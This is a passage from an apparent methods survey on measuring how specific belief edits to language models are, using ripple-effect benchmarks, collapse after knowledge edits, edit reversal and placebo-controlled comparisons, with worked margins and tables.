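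Cohen and colleagues wrote a list of dependent relations by hand for each relation they edited. Facts in any other relation count as facts to preserve, so a consequence missing from the list is tested as if it should stay the same. The table's last row lists Prince's mother as unaffected by a new sibling, which conflicts with the paper's own rule that infers a person's mother from their sibling's mother. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

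The scores cover only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. After edits to GPT-2 with ROME, the model answered 38% of the relation-specificity questions correctly, a control loss of 62 points. It also gave the right new answer to only 27% of the logical-generalisation questions and 38% of each kind of compositional question. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that performance generally declines as a consequence requires more steps of inference.

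A model can change its answer to a consequence item without drawing the inference. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on GPT-2 and found that the model gave the old answer in only 27%. In the rest, it declined to answer, named something wrong or produced unrelated text. Consequence items therefore need to be scored on whether the model gives the specific answer that R implies.

### Updated consequences and lost facts in 2026

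The term "ripple effects" has more than one meaning in this research. Cohen and colleagues use it for changes that ought to follow from an edit, while *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses it for unintended ones. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind positive and the second negative, and measures both for the same edits.

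For each edit in their sample from RippleEdits, they built one set of related facts that should change and another that should not. The *positive ripple rate* is the share of the first set on which the edited model gives the new answer. The *negative ripple rate* is the share of the second set that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards. These are the results for GPT-J, in per cent, with the difference in points:

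| Method | Consequences updated | Preserved facts lost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5 | 65.9 | −5.4 |
| MEMIT | 58.2 | 65.9 | −7.7 |
| PMET | 58.9 | 66.3 | −7.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8 | 71.2 | −4.4 |
| GLAME | 68.2 | 54.5 | 13.7 |
| Average | 62.5 | 64.7 | −2.2 |

For four of the five methods, the loss rate among facts the model should have kept was higher than the update rate among facts it should have changed. The exception, GLAME, uses a graph of related facts to carry an edit to its consequences. The difference between the two rates only approximates a specificity margin, because the update rate includes cases where the model already gave the new answer and the loss rate ignores gains. The preserved facts are also near controls, so these losses may not extend to distant subjects.

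Huang and colleagues then grouped the edits by how the original model represented the related facts. The model lost more of the facts it should have preserved when their representations were close to that of the edited fact or tightly clustered. It updated consequences best when their representations were moderately close, perhaps because very close facts with different new answers interfere with one another. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an edit can reach its consequences and damage neighbouring facts for the same reason.

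The researchers' own method plans the changes to an edited fact and its consequences together, and skips edits that look too risky. On Llama 3 8B, it scored 72.1% on logical generalisation, against 63.1% for the best competitor. On one of the two measures of preserved facts, it scored 72.4% against 58.7%. But every method in this comparison also edited the related facts directly, so the scores don't show that editing the main fact alone would also update its consequences.

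### When judges disagree about what follows

This sorting relies on judgements about hypothetical worlds, and reasonable judges may differ. Hase et al. (2024) point out that some of these judgements require expertise, that experts can disagree, and that people are poor at giving calibrated probabilities. Averaging may not help, because if half the judges put P(B | R) at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the average is 0.5, which none of them believes.

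The June 2026 study includes an audit of its sorting for 200 edits from each of three datasets. On average, 93% of the supposed consequences and 95% of the supposedly preserved facts were correct, and about one set of related facts in ten contained an error or a conflict. These figures measure precision but not how often two independent judges would agree.

Researchers should therefore report an *agreement rate*, corrected for chance. Suppose two judges decide whether each of 100 items is a control, and they agree on 85. One accepts 60 items and the other 55, so they would agree on about 51% by chance (0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.45). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judges achieved:

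κ = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

The 15 disputed items go into the doubtful class, and the researcher can then calculate the margin with and without them. In the Messi example, suppose there are 20 doubtful items and the edit changes 10 of them. Excluding them gives a control effect of 2.9 points and a margin of 87. Counting them as controls gives a control effect of 13.3 points and a margin of 77. If the conclusion is the same with either margin, the disagreement doesn't affect it.

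*Graded expectations* let the researcher use items that are neither clearly independent of the new belief nor clearly consequences of it. Instead of labeling each item, the researcher estimates its expected change in probability, P(B | R) − P(B), and compares that with the measured change. In the architect example the expected rise is 52 points, so a measured rise of 10 falls short by 42. If a doubtful item should change by 10 points and changes by 12, only 2 points are unexplained. When the judges split into two groups, the researcher should do the calculation for each group's estimate.

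### Reporting two margins

A single margin between targeted and independent items cannot distinguish a coherent belief from an isolated answer. The *target margin* is the usual T − C, with C measured on independent items only. The *consequence margin* replaces T with Q, the rise in the share of consequence items on which the model gives the answer that R implies:

consequence margin = Q − C

Each margin needs its own matched controls, because consequence items often require more reasoning than targeted items. Three hypothetical interventions show how to interpret the two margins together.

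| T | Q | C | Target margin | Consequence margin | A plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 70 | 3 | 87 | 67 | The model uses the new belief in its reasoning, and its other knowledge mostly survives |
| 90 | 5 | 3 | 87 | 2 | The model has learned an isolated answer |
| 90 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 5 | The intervention disturbed related and unrelated answers alike |

In recent work on synthetic documents, Sutradhar and Roger already score consequences separately, with causal implications and rough numerical estimates as their own categories. For most kinds of fact, their model reasoned from a new fact in its tag nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact. It did worse on events that happened after its training data ended.

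A low consequence margin may also mean that the model can't make the inference. To check this, the researcher can state R in the unaltered model's prompt and ask the same consequence questions. In RippleEdits, a prompt beginning "Imagine that" had the best overall results, ahead of methods that change the weights. If the unaltered model gets only 50% of the consequences right with such a prompt, an intervention that gets 45% right has done almost as well as could be expected.

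## Damage to the wider knowledge base

An intervention can update a belief's consequences correctly and leave near controls unchanged, yet still weaken the rest of the model's knowledge. *What happens when you train models on false facts* tests for this damage after synthetic document finetuning. It is a small study published on a forum, but it measures the target belief, its consequences and unrelated facts in the same models.

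### An experiment with three false facts

The author trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on one falsehood at a time, using falsehoods from Wang and colleagues, who had classed them as egregious. There were 40,000 documents for the false cake advice, 60,000 for the discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II in 2024, and 80,000 for the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographical location.

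A mass-mean probe on the model's middle layer measured belief on a scale from 0 to 1. For each falsehood, a language model wrote 20 *downstream* statements that the falsehood makes more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated controls. The author checked them by hand. For the falsehood about the dwarf planet, one downstream statement is that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, and one control is that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins.

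The table gives the change in the average score for each kind of statement, with the score before training in brackets.

| Model | Falsehood | Target | Downstream | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Cake | +0.53 (from 0.27) | +0.27 (from 0.48) | −0.06 (from 0.40) |
| 3B | Dwarf planet | +0.05 (from 0.94) | +0.05 (from 0.82) | 0 (from 0.38) |
| 3B | Mathematics | +0.21 (from 0.68) | +0.10 (from 0.64) | −0.22 (from 0.59) |
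| 8B | Cake | +0.38 (from 0.09) | −0.02 (from 0.47) | −0.05 (from 0.40) |
| 8B | Dwarf planet | +0.09 (from 0.85) | −0.06 (from 0.68) | −0.03 (from 0.29) |
| 8B | Mathematics | +0.54 (from 0.40) | +0.16 (from 0.44) | −0.26 (from 0.54) |

Belief in the target claim rose in all six models. The dwarf planet claim is a poor test because both models already rated it as probably true, so their ratings could not rise much.

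If training simply raised the probe's score for every statement, the scores for a downstream statement and its negation would rise together. Taking half the difference between their changes removes this shared rise. In the 8B model, the result is +0.21 for mathematics, +0.015 for cake and −0.015 for the dwarf planet, so only the false claim about mathematics clearly spread to its consequences. In the 3B model, the result is +0.16 for mathematics, +0.165 for cake and +0.025 for the dwarf planet.

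The author reports that the 3B model's control beliefs also moved, while the 8B model's stayed largely stable. The post shows the size of these shifts only in a chart, without the numbers needed to calculate an exact specificity margin with the intended controls.

### The gap between true and false statements

A separate test used 40 simple statements, including that the Great Wall of China is in China (true) and that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games* (false). The gap is the average score of the true statements minus the average score of the false ones. For comparison, the author also trained the 8B model on 80,000 examples each of travel-booking dialogues, conversations with a helpful assistant, and mathematics problems.

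| Training data | 3B: true | 3B: false | 3B: gap | 8B: true | 8B: false | 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: cake | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: dwarf planet | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel dialogues | – | – | – | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
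| Assistant conversations | – | – | – | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The gap shrank in all six models trained on falsehoods. The 3B models rated false statements as more plausible, with little change in their ratings of true ones, while the 8B models rated true statements as less plausible, with little change in their ratings of false ones.

This difference matters when such statements serve as far controls. The next table shows results for the 8B model with these statements as far controls. Any movement towards the wrong answer counts as a loss, and all figures are in points.

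| Falsehood | Target effect | Loss on true statements | Loss on false statements | Margin, true controls | Margin, false controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 38 | 7 | 2 | 31 | 36 |
| Dwarf planet | 9 | 14 | 1 | −5 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 54 | 20 | 1 | 34 | 53 |

The mathematics training seems to have done almost no general damage when the controls are false statements, but the margin is 19 points smaller when they are true statements. A control set should therefore contain both kinds, with a separate score for each.

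### Does false content do the harm?

The author concludes that exposure to false facts in particular makes true and false statements harder to separate. The two sets of dialogues support this, because the same number of neutral or truthful examples left the gap unchanged. The mathematics problems are evidence against it, because they lowered the gap by 0.13, more than the false cake documents did (0.10) and nearly as much as the average falsehood (0.15). The author suggests that the change of subject matter may be responsible, but such a change could also explain the effect of the synthetic documents, which differ from the model's earlier training text in both style and topic.

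The number of documents may also be a cause. In the 8B model, the gap fell by 0.10 after 40,000 documents, 0.15 after 60,000 and 0.21 after 80,000, almost exactly in proportion. But the 3B model shows no such pattern, and 80,000 dialogues had no effect, so quantity can't be the whole explanation. The study also lacks the natural control, a training set of synthetic documents about true facts, so it can't separate the effect of the documents' falsity from the effects of their other features.

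Churina and colleagues provide some independent support. When they trained Qwen models on misinformation, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, fell significantly in every condition, even when only a tenth of the passages were false. Training without the falsehoods shifted scores only modestly. They report the falls as Cohen's *d*, which divides a change by the spread of the measurements. The very large values therefore show that the decline is reliable, but not how many points the models lost. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, and on an alignment test mostly did not change significantly, and scores on a logic test rose in the largest model. A researcher could therefore find damage, no significant change or a gain, depending on the benchmark.

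Sampling error also limits the forum study. If half of the 40 statements are true and their score changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 within each half, the standard error of the change in the gap is 0.06, and the 95% interval for the cake result runs from −0.02 to 0.22. A test of this size could not distinguish the effect of the mathematics problems from that of the falsehoods. All six gaps shrank, which is better evidence of a real decline, although the models all rated the same statements and each setting had only one training run.

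The author also checked whether the probe had become unreliable by refitting it after training. This did not restore the gap, and the old and new probe directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical, so a rotated direction is unlikely to explain the result. These checks do not establish the post's claim that truth became less *separable*. If every true statement scored 0.70 and every false one 0.03, a probe could still tell them apart perfectly. The average scores moved closer together, which could reflect lower confidence with no loss of the ability to classify statements. The share of statements on the correct side of a refitted threshold would show whether that ability declined.

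Beliefs near 0 or 1 moved more than beliefs near 0.5. The rank correlation between a statement's score before training and its change averaged −0.67 for downstream statements and −0.39 for negations. Some of this correlation is expected because a score of 0.98 has almost no room to rise, and some may be regression to the mean. The controls showed no such trend, so the effect may be real for beliefs related to the falsehood. But it does not extend to all of the model's beliefs, since the simple false statements started at 0.02 in the 8B model and rose by at most 0.02.

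### How general damage changes a margin

General damage can leave a margin positive, shrink it or make it negative. Let H_T be the number of points by which the targeted score exceeds guessing before the intervention, and H_C the same for the controls. Suppose the intervention removes a share *t* of the targeted knowledge, and general damage removes a share *s* of whatever remains in both sets. Then

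T = H_T [1 − (1 − t)(1 − s)]

C = H_C × s

M = H_T × t(1 − s) + s(H_T − H_C)

If both sets start equally far above guessing, the last term is zero and the margin is H_T × t(1 − s). Damage therefore shrinks the margin but can't make it negative. With unequal starting points, the margin can be positive or negative. The table gives an example of each case with four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%.

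| Case | t | s | Targeted score | Control score | Target effect | Control effect | Margin | Margin without damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light damage | 0.8 | 0.1 | 90 → 36.7 | 90 → 83.5 | 53.3 | 6.5 | 46.8 | 52 |
| Target at its floor | 1 | 0.5 | 90 → 25 | 90 → 57.5 | 65 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 65 |
| Controls have further to fall | 1 | 0.6 | 55 → 25 | 95 → 53 | 30 | 42 | −12 | 30 |

In the second row, the intervention has removed all the targeted knowledge, so the targeted score cannot fall further and any additional damage affects only the controls. The margin is 32.5, the same as for an intervention that removes half the targeted knowledge and harms nothing else. In the third row, the margin is negative even though the intervention has again removed all the targeted knowledge. A negative margin is therefore good evidence of general damage, but it is not good evidence that the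 intervention spared the target.

If the intervention has no target, *t* is zero and the margin is s(H_T − H_C). The false margin is therefore largest for a completely ruined model when the targeted items start further above guessing (H_T > H_C).

### Collapse after knowledge edits

It is easy to ruin a model by accident. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* that a single ROME edit could do it. In GPT-2 XL, 77 CounterFact edits each ruined the model, as did 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama 2 7B. In the GPT models, the subject of these edits was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. The table shows the most damaged Llama model's results on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense; HellaSwag, a four-option test; and LAMBADA, an open test of predicting a missing word.

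| Test | Guessing | Before | After one edit | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 78.5% | 50.9% | 27.6 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.1% | 26.1% | 31.0 |
| LAMBADA | 0% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 68.1 |

The model's scores fell nearly to the level of guessing on all three tests, but the losses in points differ greatly because guessing scores higher on some tests than on others. If the targeted items were open questions like LAMBADA and the controls were two-option questions like PIQA, this general damage would produce a specificity margin of about 40 points, or about −40 if the formats were swapped.

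Yang and colleagues recommend *perplexity* as a quick test for collapse. It measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, calculated as the exponential of the average negative log-probability of each token. One edit to GPT-2 XL replaced Apple with Microsoft as the maker of the program Motion. The edited model had a perfect locality score, but its perplexity rose from about 68 to 6,275 and its PIQA score fell close to guessing. Another edit changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto and had a locality score of zero, but the model's perplexity and PIQA score barely changed.

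The researchers also applied edits one after another. With edits chosen because they had caused collapse, nearly every combination of method and model failed within 60 edits. After 107 ordinary edits, ROME had barely changed Llama 2's scores. With MEMIT, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of open factual questions, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%, although Yang and colleagues say that MEMIT also barely changed the scores. Accuracy on PIQA fell only from 78.5% to 70.7%, so someone who relied on PIQA would have missed the loss of almost all the correct factual answers.

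### Newer editing methods

AlphaEdit tries to prevent such damage by construction. Each fact to preserve has a key *k*, the input that retrieves it from a weight matrix W. The method multiplies every weight change Δ by a matrix P that removes any effect on the preserved keys, so that

(W + ΔP)k = Wk

If this held for every fact outside the edit, the control effect would be zero. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the share of edits on which the new answer was more probable than the old one rose from 7.8% to 99.3%, but the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The margin is about 71 points, even with a serious control loss of 20.5 points. On ZsRE, whose controls are much less sensitive, the control score rose by one point.

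Performance stayed stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened general abilities and the refusal of unsafe requests. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that AlphaEdit's general abilities collapsed over 10,000 edits to a Llama 3 model. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), the guarantee is incomplete because AlphaEdit estimates P from a finite sample of keys, so each edit slightly affects other knowledge, and these effects accumulate.

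In other models the collapse can come much earlier. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits in each of five pairings of an editing method with a model. Three of them fell to roughly chance on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%:

| Method and model | MMLU after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 24.3% |
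| Aggressive finetuning, Mistral-7B | 21.3% |

Throughout these runs, every edit succeeded and the usual locality scores looked normal. MEMIT did well on Qwen, where MMLU fell only from 62.8% to 60.5%, so the outcome depends on the combination of method and model. Anand used 20,000 text samples instead of the usual 100,000 to estimate the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit use. AlphaEdit's protection depends on such an estimate, so the smaller sample may have contributed to its early collapse.

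An unchanged MMLU score does not rule out general damage either. With gentler finetuning, the Qwen model had exactly its original MMLU score after 1,000 edits. Anand then gave it questions about facts that nobody had edited, along with documents that agreed or disagreed with what it remembered. The question was whether the model still trusted its memory and the documents in the right cases. To measure this, Anand used

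log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer)

where both probabilities depend on the question and the document. Before editing, this difference varied widely, so the model treated some facts very differently from others. After editing, its spread was 36% smaller when the document made a false claim, and the model's confidence was a worse guide to when it was right. When three competing documents accompanied each question, accuracy fell from 59% to 47%. Perplexity had tripled from 9.8 to 29.0, so a standard test of text prediction would have given some warning.

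Other recent results are more encouraging. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports that teaching a model new facts through stories and reasoning led to no loss on MMLU and only a modest loss of earlier edits over five batches. Given Anand's results, the MMLU score is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

Changing one belief usually takes far fewer edits than these experiments used. But even a single ROME edit can collapse a model, so perplexity is worth checking after any number of edits, and the check takes little work compared with the rest of an evaluation.

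### Does reversal restore the old belief?

A researcher may want to remove a false belief once an experiment is over. Removing it does not necessarily restore the original belief, and it may affect other beliefs.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to reverse ROME edits without access to the original weights. Their method writes the edited weight matrix as a sum of simple components, ordered from largest to smallest:

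W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

An edit tends to be concentrated in the largest components, so the researchers deleted the first few. The table shows the result of deleting 15 from each of 310 models that had one edit. An answer counts as restored if the model's most probable next token is the same as before the edit.

| Model | Original answer restored | Edited answer remains | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
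| GPT-2 XL | 93.9% | 1.0% | 5.2% |
| GPT-J | 78.7% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 6.5% | 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.6% | 24.5% | 12.9% |

In GPT-J, the false answer almost disappeared, but about a fifth of the facts ended up with a third answer. Measuring only the fall in false answers would greatly overstate how well the method restored the old beliefs.

Deleting whole components can also undo other edits. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, made 100 edits to a model and tried to reverse only 50 of them. They compared three methods: global reversal, which deletes the largest components; selective reversal, which shrinks only the parts of those components that seem to carry the chosen edits; and re-editing, which uses AlphaEdit to push the model's predictions for the chosen facts back towards an estimate of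 the original ones.

Their results allow an approximate specificity margin for reversal. The target effect is the rise in the share of chosen facts whose top next token matches the original model's, and the control effect is the share of the other 50 edits whose top token changed. These are the figures for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, in points:

| Original edits | Reversal method | Target effect | Control effect | Margin |
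|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Global | 51 | 69 | −18 |
| ROME | Selective | 48 | 16 | 32 |
| ROME | Re-editing | 48 | 9 | 39 |
| AlphaEdit | Global | 25 | 65 | −40 |
| AlphaEdit | Selective | 24 | 43 | −19 |
| AlphaEdit | Re-editing | 25 | 21 | 4 |

For each kind of edit, the three methods restored almost the same share of the chosen facts but differed greatly in how many other edits they changed. AlphaEdit's changes were harder to reverse selectively than ROME's. Re-editing did best here, but on ZsRE selective reversal usually preserved more of the other edits. The controls are implanted facts, which may be more fragile than knowledge from the model's original training. These margins therefore measure how far a reversal spreads to other edits, not how much general knowledge it destroys.

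False beliefs implanted by training also seem partly reversible. Churina and colleagues copied activations from the original model into the one trained on misinformation, which restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases. Copying helped less when the false belief was stronger. The method needs the original model, so it is more useful for finding where the false belief takes effect than for repairing the model.

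None of these experiments trains a false belief away with further documents. Ordinary control questions could not show whether such training had changed only that belief. Suppose a model believes that cakes bake at 450 °F, and training on correct recipes brings back 350 °F. The recipes may have restored one belief, or they may have made the model more inclined to give the conventional answer to any question. Questions about capital cities would not reveal this general shift, because the model already gives the conventional, correct answers to them.

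The solution is to implant a second, unrelated falsehood and leave it out of the reversal training. Suppose the model has also learned that honeybees fly at over 80 miles per hour, and it gives both the false cake answer and the false bee answer 90% of the time. After training on correct recipes, it gives the false cake answer 5% of the time and the false bee answer 50% of the time. The target effect is 85 percentage points, the control effect is 40 and the margin is 45. The recipes contained nothing about bees, so much of the change was general.

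The researcher should also compare the final model with the original one. Suppose accuracy on ordinary controls was 92% at first, 86% after implanting the false belief and 84% after reversing it. The reversal lowered accuracy by only 2 points, but the final model is still 8 points below the original, even if its answers about cakes match the original's.

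## Comparison with a control intervention

Control items show what else an intervention changed, but not whether a different intervention of equal strength would also have changed the target. Suppose a model's belief about cake temperatures is so easy to change that training on 40,000 confident documents about any subject would change it. If the control items test beliefs that are harder to change, training on false documents about cake would produce a large margin even if their content made no difference. Matching the target and control items on confidence reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

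A *control intervention*, or placebo, tests for this directly. It is similar to the real intervention in kind and strength but has a different target or none. The researcher then tests the model that received the placebo on the same targeted and control items.

### The double comparison

The *double comparison* is the margin under the real intervention minus the margin under the placebo:

D = (T_real − C_real) − (T_placebo − C_placebo)

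The table adds a made-up placebo to the earlier example, in which a model lost 38 points on the targeted items and 3 on the controls.

| | Target effect | Control effect | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real intervention | 38 | 3 | 35 |
| Placebo | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Difference | 26 | 0 | 26 |

The placebo was not aimed at the target but still produced a margin of 9 points, so only 26 of the real intervention's 35 points are evidence of targeting. If the placebo's margin had been 33 points, the double comparison would have given 2 points, and the real intervention would have been hardly more specific than the placebo.

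To see what the second subtraction achieves, suppose that general damage equals the strength of the intervention multiplied by the fragility of the items. Let a_R and a_P be the strengths of the real intervention and the placebo, f_T and f_C the fragility of the targeted and control items, and τ the targeted effect. Then

M_real = τ + a_R (f_T − f_C)

M_placebo = a_P (f_T − f_C)

D = τ + (a_R − a_P)(f_T − f_C)

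The error in D is the difference in strength between the two interventions times the difference in fragility between the two sets of items, so it disappears if either difference is zero. In the example, both interventions have strength 1, and the fragilities are 12 and 3. A placebo of half the strength would have a margin of 4.5 and give a double comparison of 30.5, which is 4.5 points too high. The margin alone would be 9 points too high.

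The scores from before the intervention cancel out of D because both models started as the same model. If accuracy on the targeted items ends at 57% after the real intervention and 83% after the placebo, and accuracy on the controls ends at 92% after both, D is (83 − 57) − (92 − 92) = 26 points. Comparing with the placebo also cancels most of the false loss that comes from keeping only items the original model answered correctly, because both altered models tend to miss items the original got right by luck.

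Subtracting the placebo's margin adds uncertainty. Suppose the placebo changes 15 of 100 targeted answers from right to wrong and 3 from wrong to right, while the corresponding counts on the controls are 6 and 3. Treating all four effects as independent gives D a standard error of 7.9 points and a 95% interval from about 10 to 42. Comparing the two models item by item usually narrows the interval, because they tend to lose the same fragile facts. Variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. If margins vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 7 points, one real run and one placebo run give D a standard error of 10 points from this source alone. Five runs of each reduce it to 4.4 points.

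### Placebos from weak to strict

Placebos differ in how closely they resemble the real intervention. The table lists five kinds, roughly from the weakest test to the strictest, with the cake belief as the example.

| Placebo | What it holds fixed | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Random change of equal size:** add a random vector as long as the steering vector, or random noise as large as the change in weights | The size of the change | Any change learned from data might have the same effect |
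| **Shuffled labels:** rebuild the steering vector after randomly swapping the true and false statement in each pair | The size, the examples and the procedure | The real vector might disturb the model more |
| **Equal disruption:** scale a random vector until it changes answers on other subjects as much as the real one does | The effect on unrelated answers | Training on any text about cakes might have the same effect |
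| **Matched neutral or true text:** train on 40,000 documents that give 350 °F | The amount, format, style and subject of the text | Any false text might have the same effect |
| **Rival target:** train on 40,000 documents that give 250 °F, or on as many about honeybees that fly at 80 miles per hour | The recipe and the falsity of the text | Only what distinguishes the two targets |

The order is approximate. For instance, a vector that causes equal disruption no longer comes from the same examples as the real one. The first three kinds mainly suit steering, and the last two also suit training. The false-facts study used travel dialogues and mathematics problems as neutral text, but these matched the false documents only in number, not in style or subject.

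### Three placebos for steering

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering vectors with random, shuffled and equally disruptive placebos. Each vector was a model's average activations on answers that show a behaviour minus its average activations on answers that lack it. Raj used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusing requests and agreeing with whatever the user thinks. The score was the probability the model gave to the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options. Raj chose each vector's layer and strength using one set of questions, then tested 109 settings on new questions, with 20 random draws of each placebo per setting.

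The real vectors moved the score by 12.4 points on average in the intended direction. The placebos did almost nothing on average.

| Placebo | Average effect in the four models (points) | Settings where the real vector beat the placebo's 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal size | −0.1 to 0.4 | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | −1.1 to 0.9 | 72% |
| Random, equal disruption | 0.0 to 1.4 | 84% |

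To equalise disruption, Raj measured the KL divergence on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and adjusted each random vector until its divergence was within 10% of the real vector's. This succeeded in about 95% of attempts, but in only 82% for the Mistral model.

Shuffled labels were the hardest placebo to beat, although their average effect was near zero. A likely reason is that a shuffled vector keeps part of the real one by chance. Suppose each pair of answers gives a difference m + eᵢ, where m is the real direction and eᵢ is noise of typical length σ spread over many dimensions. Random swaps mostly cancel both parts, but the researcher then stretches the result to the length of the real vector, which restores what is left of m. The cosine similarity between the shuffled vector and m is typically around

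‖m‖ / √(‖m‖² + σ²)

and is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the noise is three times as long as m, the similarity is about 0.3, however many pairs there are. Some shuffled vectors therefore steer towards the behaviour and others away from it. A researcher who drew only one could find a strong placebo effect in either direction.

An intervention that beats a placebo on its target may still change other behaviour. Raj had chosen settings that should lower scores on MMLU and two other tests by no more than 3 points. At these settings, accuracy on arithmetic word problems fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Raj compared the intervention with the placebo only on the target behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether their effects on other tasks differed. None of the seven behaviours is a belief about a fact, so the study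 provides a method for testing interventions on beliefs but no direct evidence about them.

### Beating a random placebo but not a rival

A vector can outperform random vectors without outperforming a vector for a rival target. When Xu and Sun tuned their Kantian and utilitarian vectors, three settings looked useful, and all three beat random vectors by the required 1/24 of the scale. But the vector for the rival framework raised the intended score about as much. A random vector contains nothing from the instruction used to make the real one, so comparing the two can't show whether any instruction about ethics would have the same effect.

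Their *competing-target test* uses the rival vector as the placebo. The researcher builds both vectors from the same dilemmas by the same steps, applies each in turn, and compares the score for framework t:

Spec(t) = score for t under the vector for t − score for t under the rival vector

Xu and Sun average this over the two frameworks. If the rival framework's score is the control, the double comparison is twice that average, so their tolerance of 1/12 corresponds to a double comparison of 1/6.

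The Kantian and utilitarian vectors were nearly the same. Only 5 to 8% of their squared length lay along the direction that separates the two frameworks. The part they shared resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework. At the larger of two strengths, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical responses in a twentieth to a third of cases, depending on the model.

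To check that some vectors can pass the test, Xu and Sun also tried vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. At twice their natural length, these passed the 1/12 threshold in all three models. The experiment tested ways of reasoning and writing rather than factual beliefs, but a vector for a false belief could have the same fault. If a researcher builds it by contrasting false statements about cakes with true ones, most of it may encode "state something false". A vector built the same way from statements about honeybees would show this if it also made the model prefer 450 °F.

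Li and Subramani (2026) found the same pattern in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* when they removed *circuits*, small sets of a model's parts that each seem to be responsible for a task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, such as addition and school science questions, in five open models, then set each circuit's activations to zero and measured the drop in accuracy. Their *specificity gap* is the drop on a task after removing its own circuit minus the average drop on that task after removing each of the other five circuits instead.

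| Parts that make up the circuit | Gap, first method of finding circuits | Gap, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Single neurons in the feed-forward blocks | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

For most tasks, removing the task's circuit of attention heads and feed-forward blocks hurt performance more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. Removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much, because the circuits shared most of their feed-forward blocks. The random comparison alone would therefore have made the circuits look more task-specific than they were.

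In one model, Li and Subramani also tested circuits made of *features*, which are patterns that a separately trained network extracts from the activations. The gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy, close to the 29.7% for neurons, while there was no gap for heads or blocks. Individual tasks again differed from the average. For example, removing the neuron circuit for working out from a sentence who received an object did not change accuracy on that task. These results are about tasks, not beliefs, so again only the method applies here, though the results are relevant to editing methods that change whole feed-forward layers.

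The specificity gap compares different interventions on the same items, whereas the specificity margin compares the effects of one intervention across different items. Averaging the gap over all six tasks partly combines these comparisons, because each circuit serves once as the real intervention and five times as a placebo. Differences in strength between circuits then cancel if they add the same amount of damage on every task.

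Researchers can use the same design for beliefs without training extra placebo models if they implant several falsehoods, one per model, and test every model on every falsehood. The figures below are made up and show the rise in false answers, in points.

| Falsehood in the training documents | Questions about cakes | About honeybees | About gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake at 450 °F | 85 | 6 | 4 |
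| Honeybees fly at over 80 mph | 9 | 70 | 5 |
| Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | 8 | 10 | 60 |

False answers rise by an average of 72 points when the questions match the training and 7 when they don't, a difference of 65. For the cake belief alone, the controls are the honeybee and gravity models, which raised false answers about cakes by 8.5 points on average. The cake model raised them by 85, so 76.5 of those points depend on the cake documents. Slocum and colleagues trained the kind of models this design needs, implanting 24 falsehoods one at a time.

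### Training on neutral, correct or opposite text

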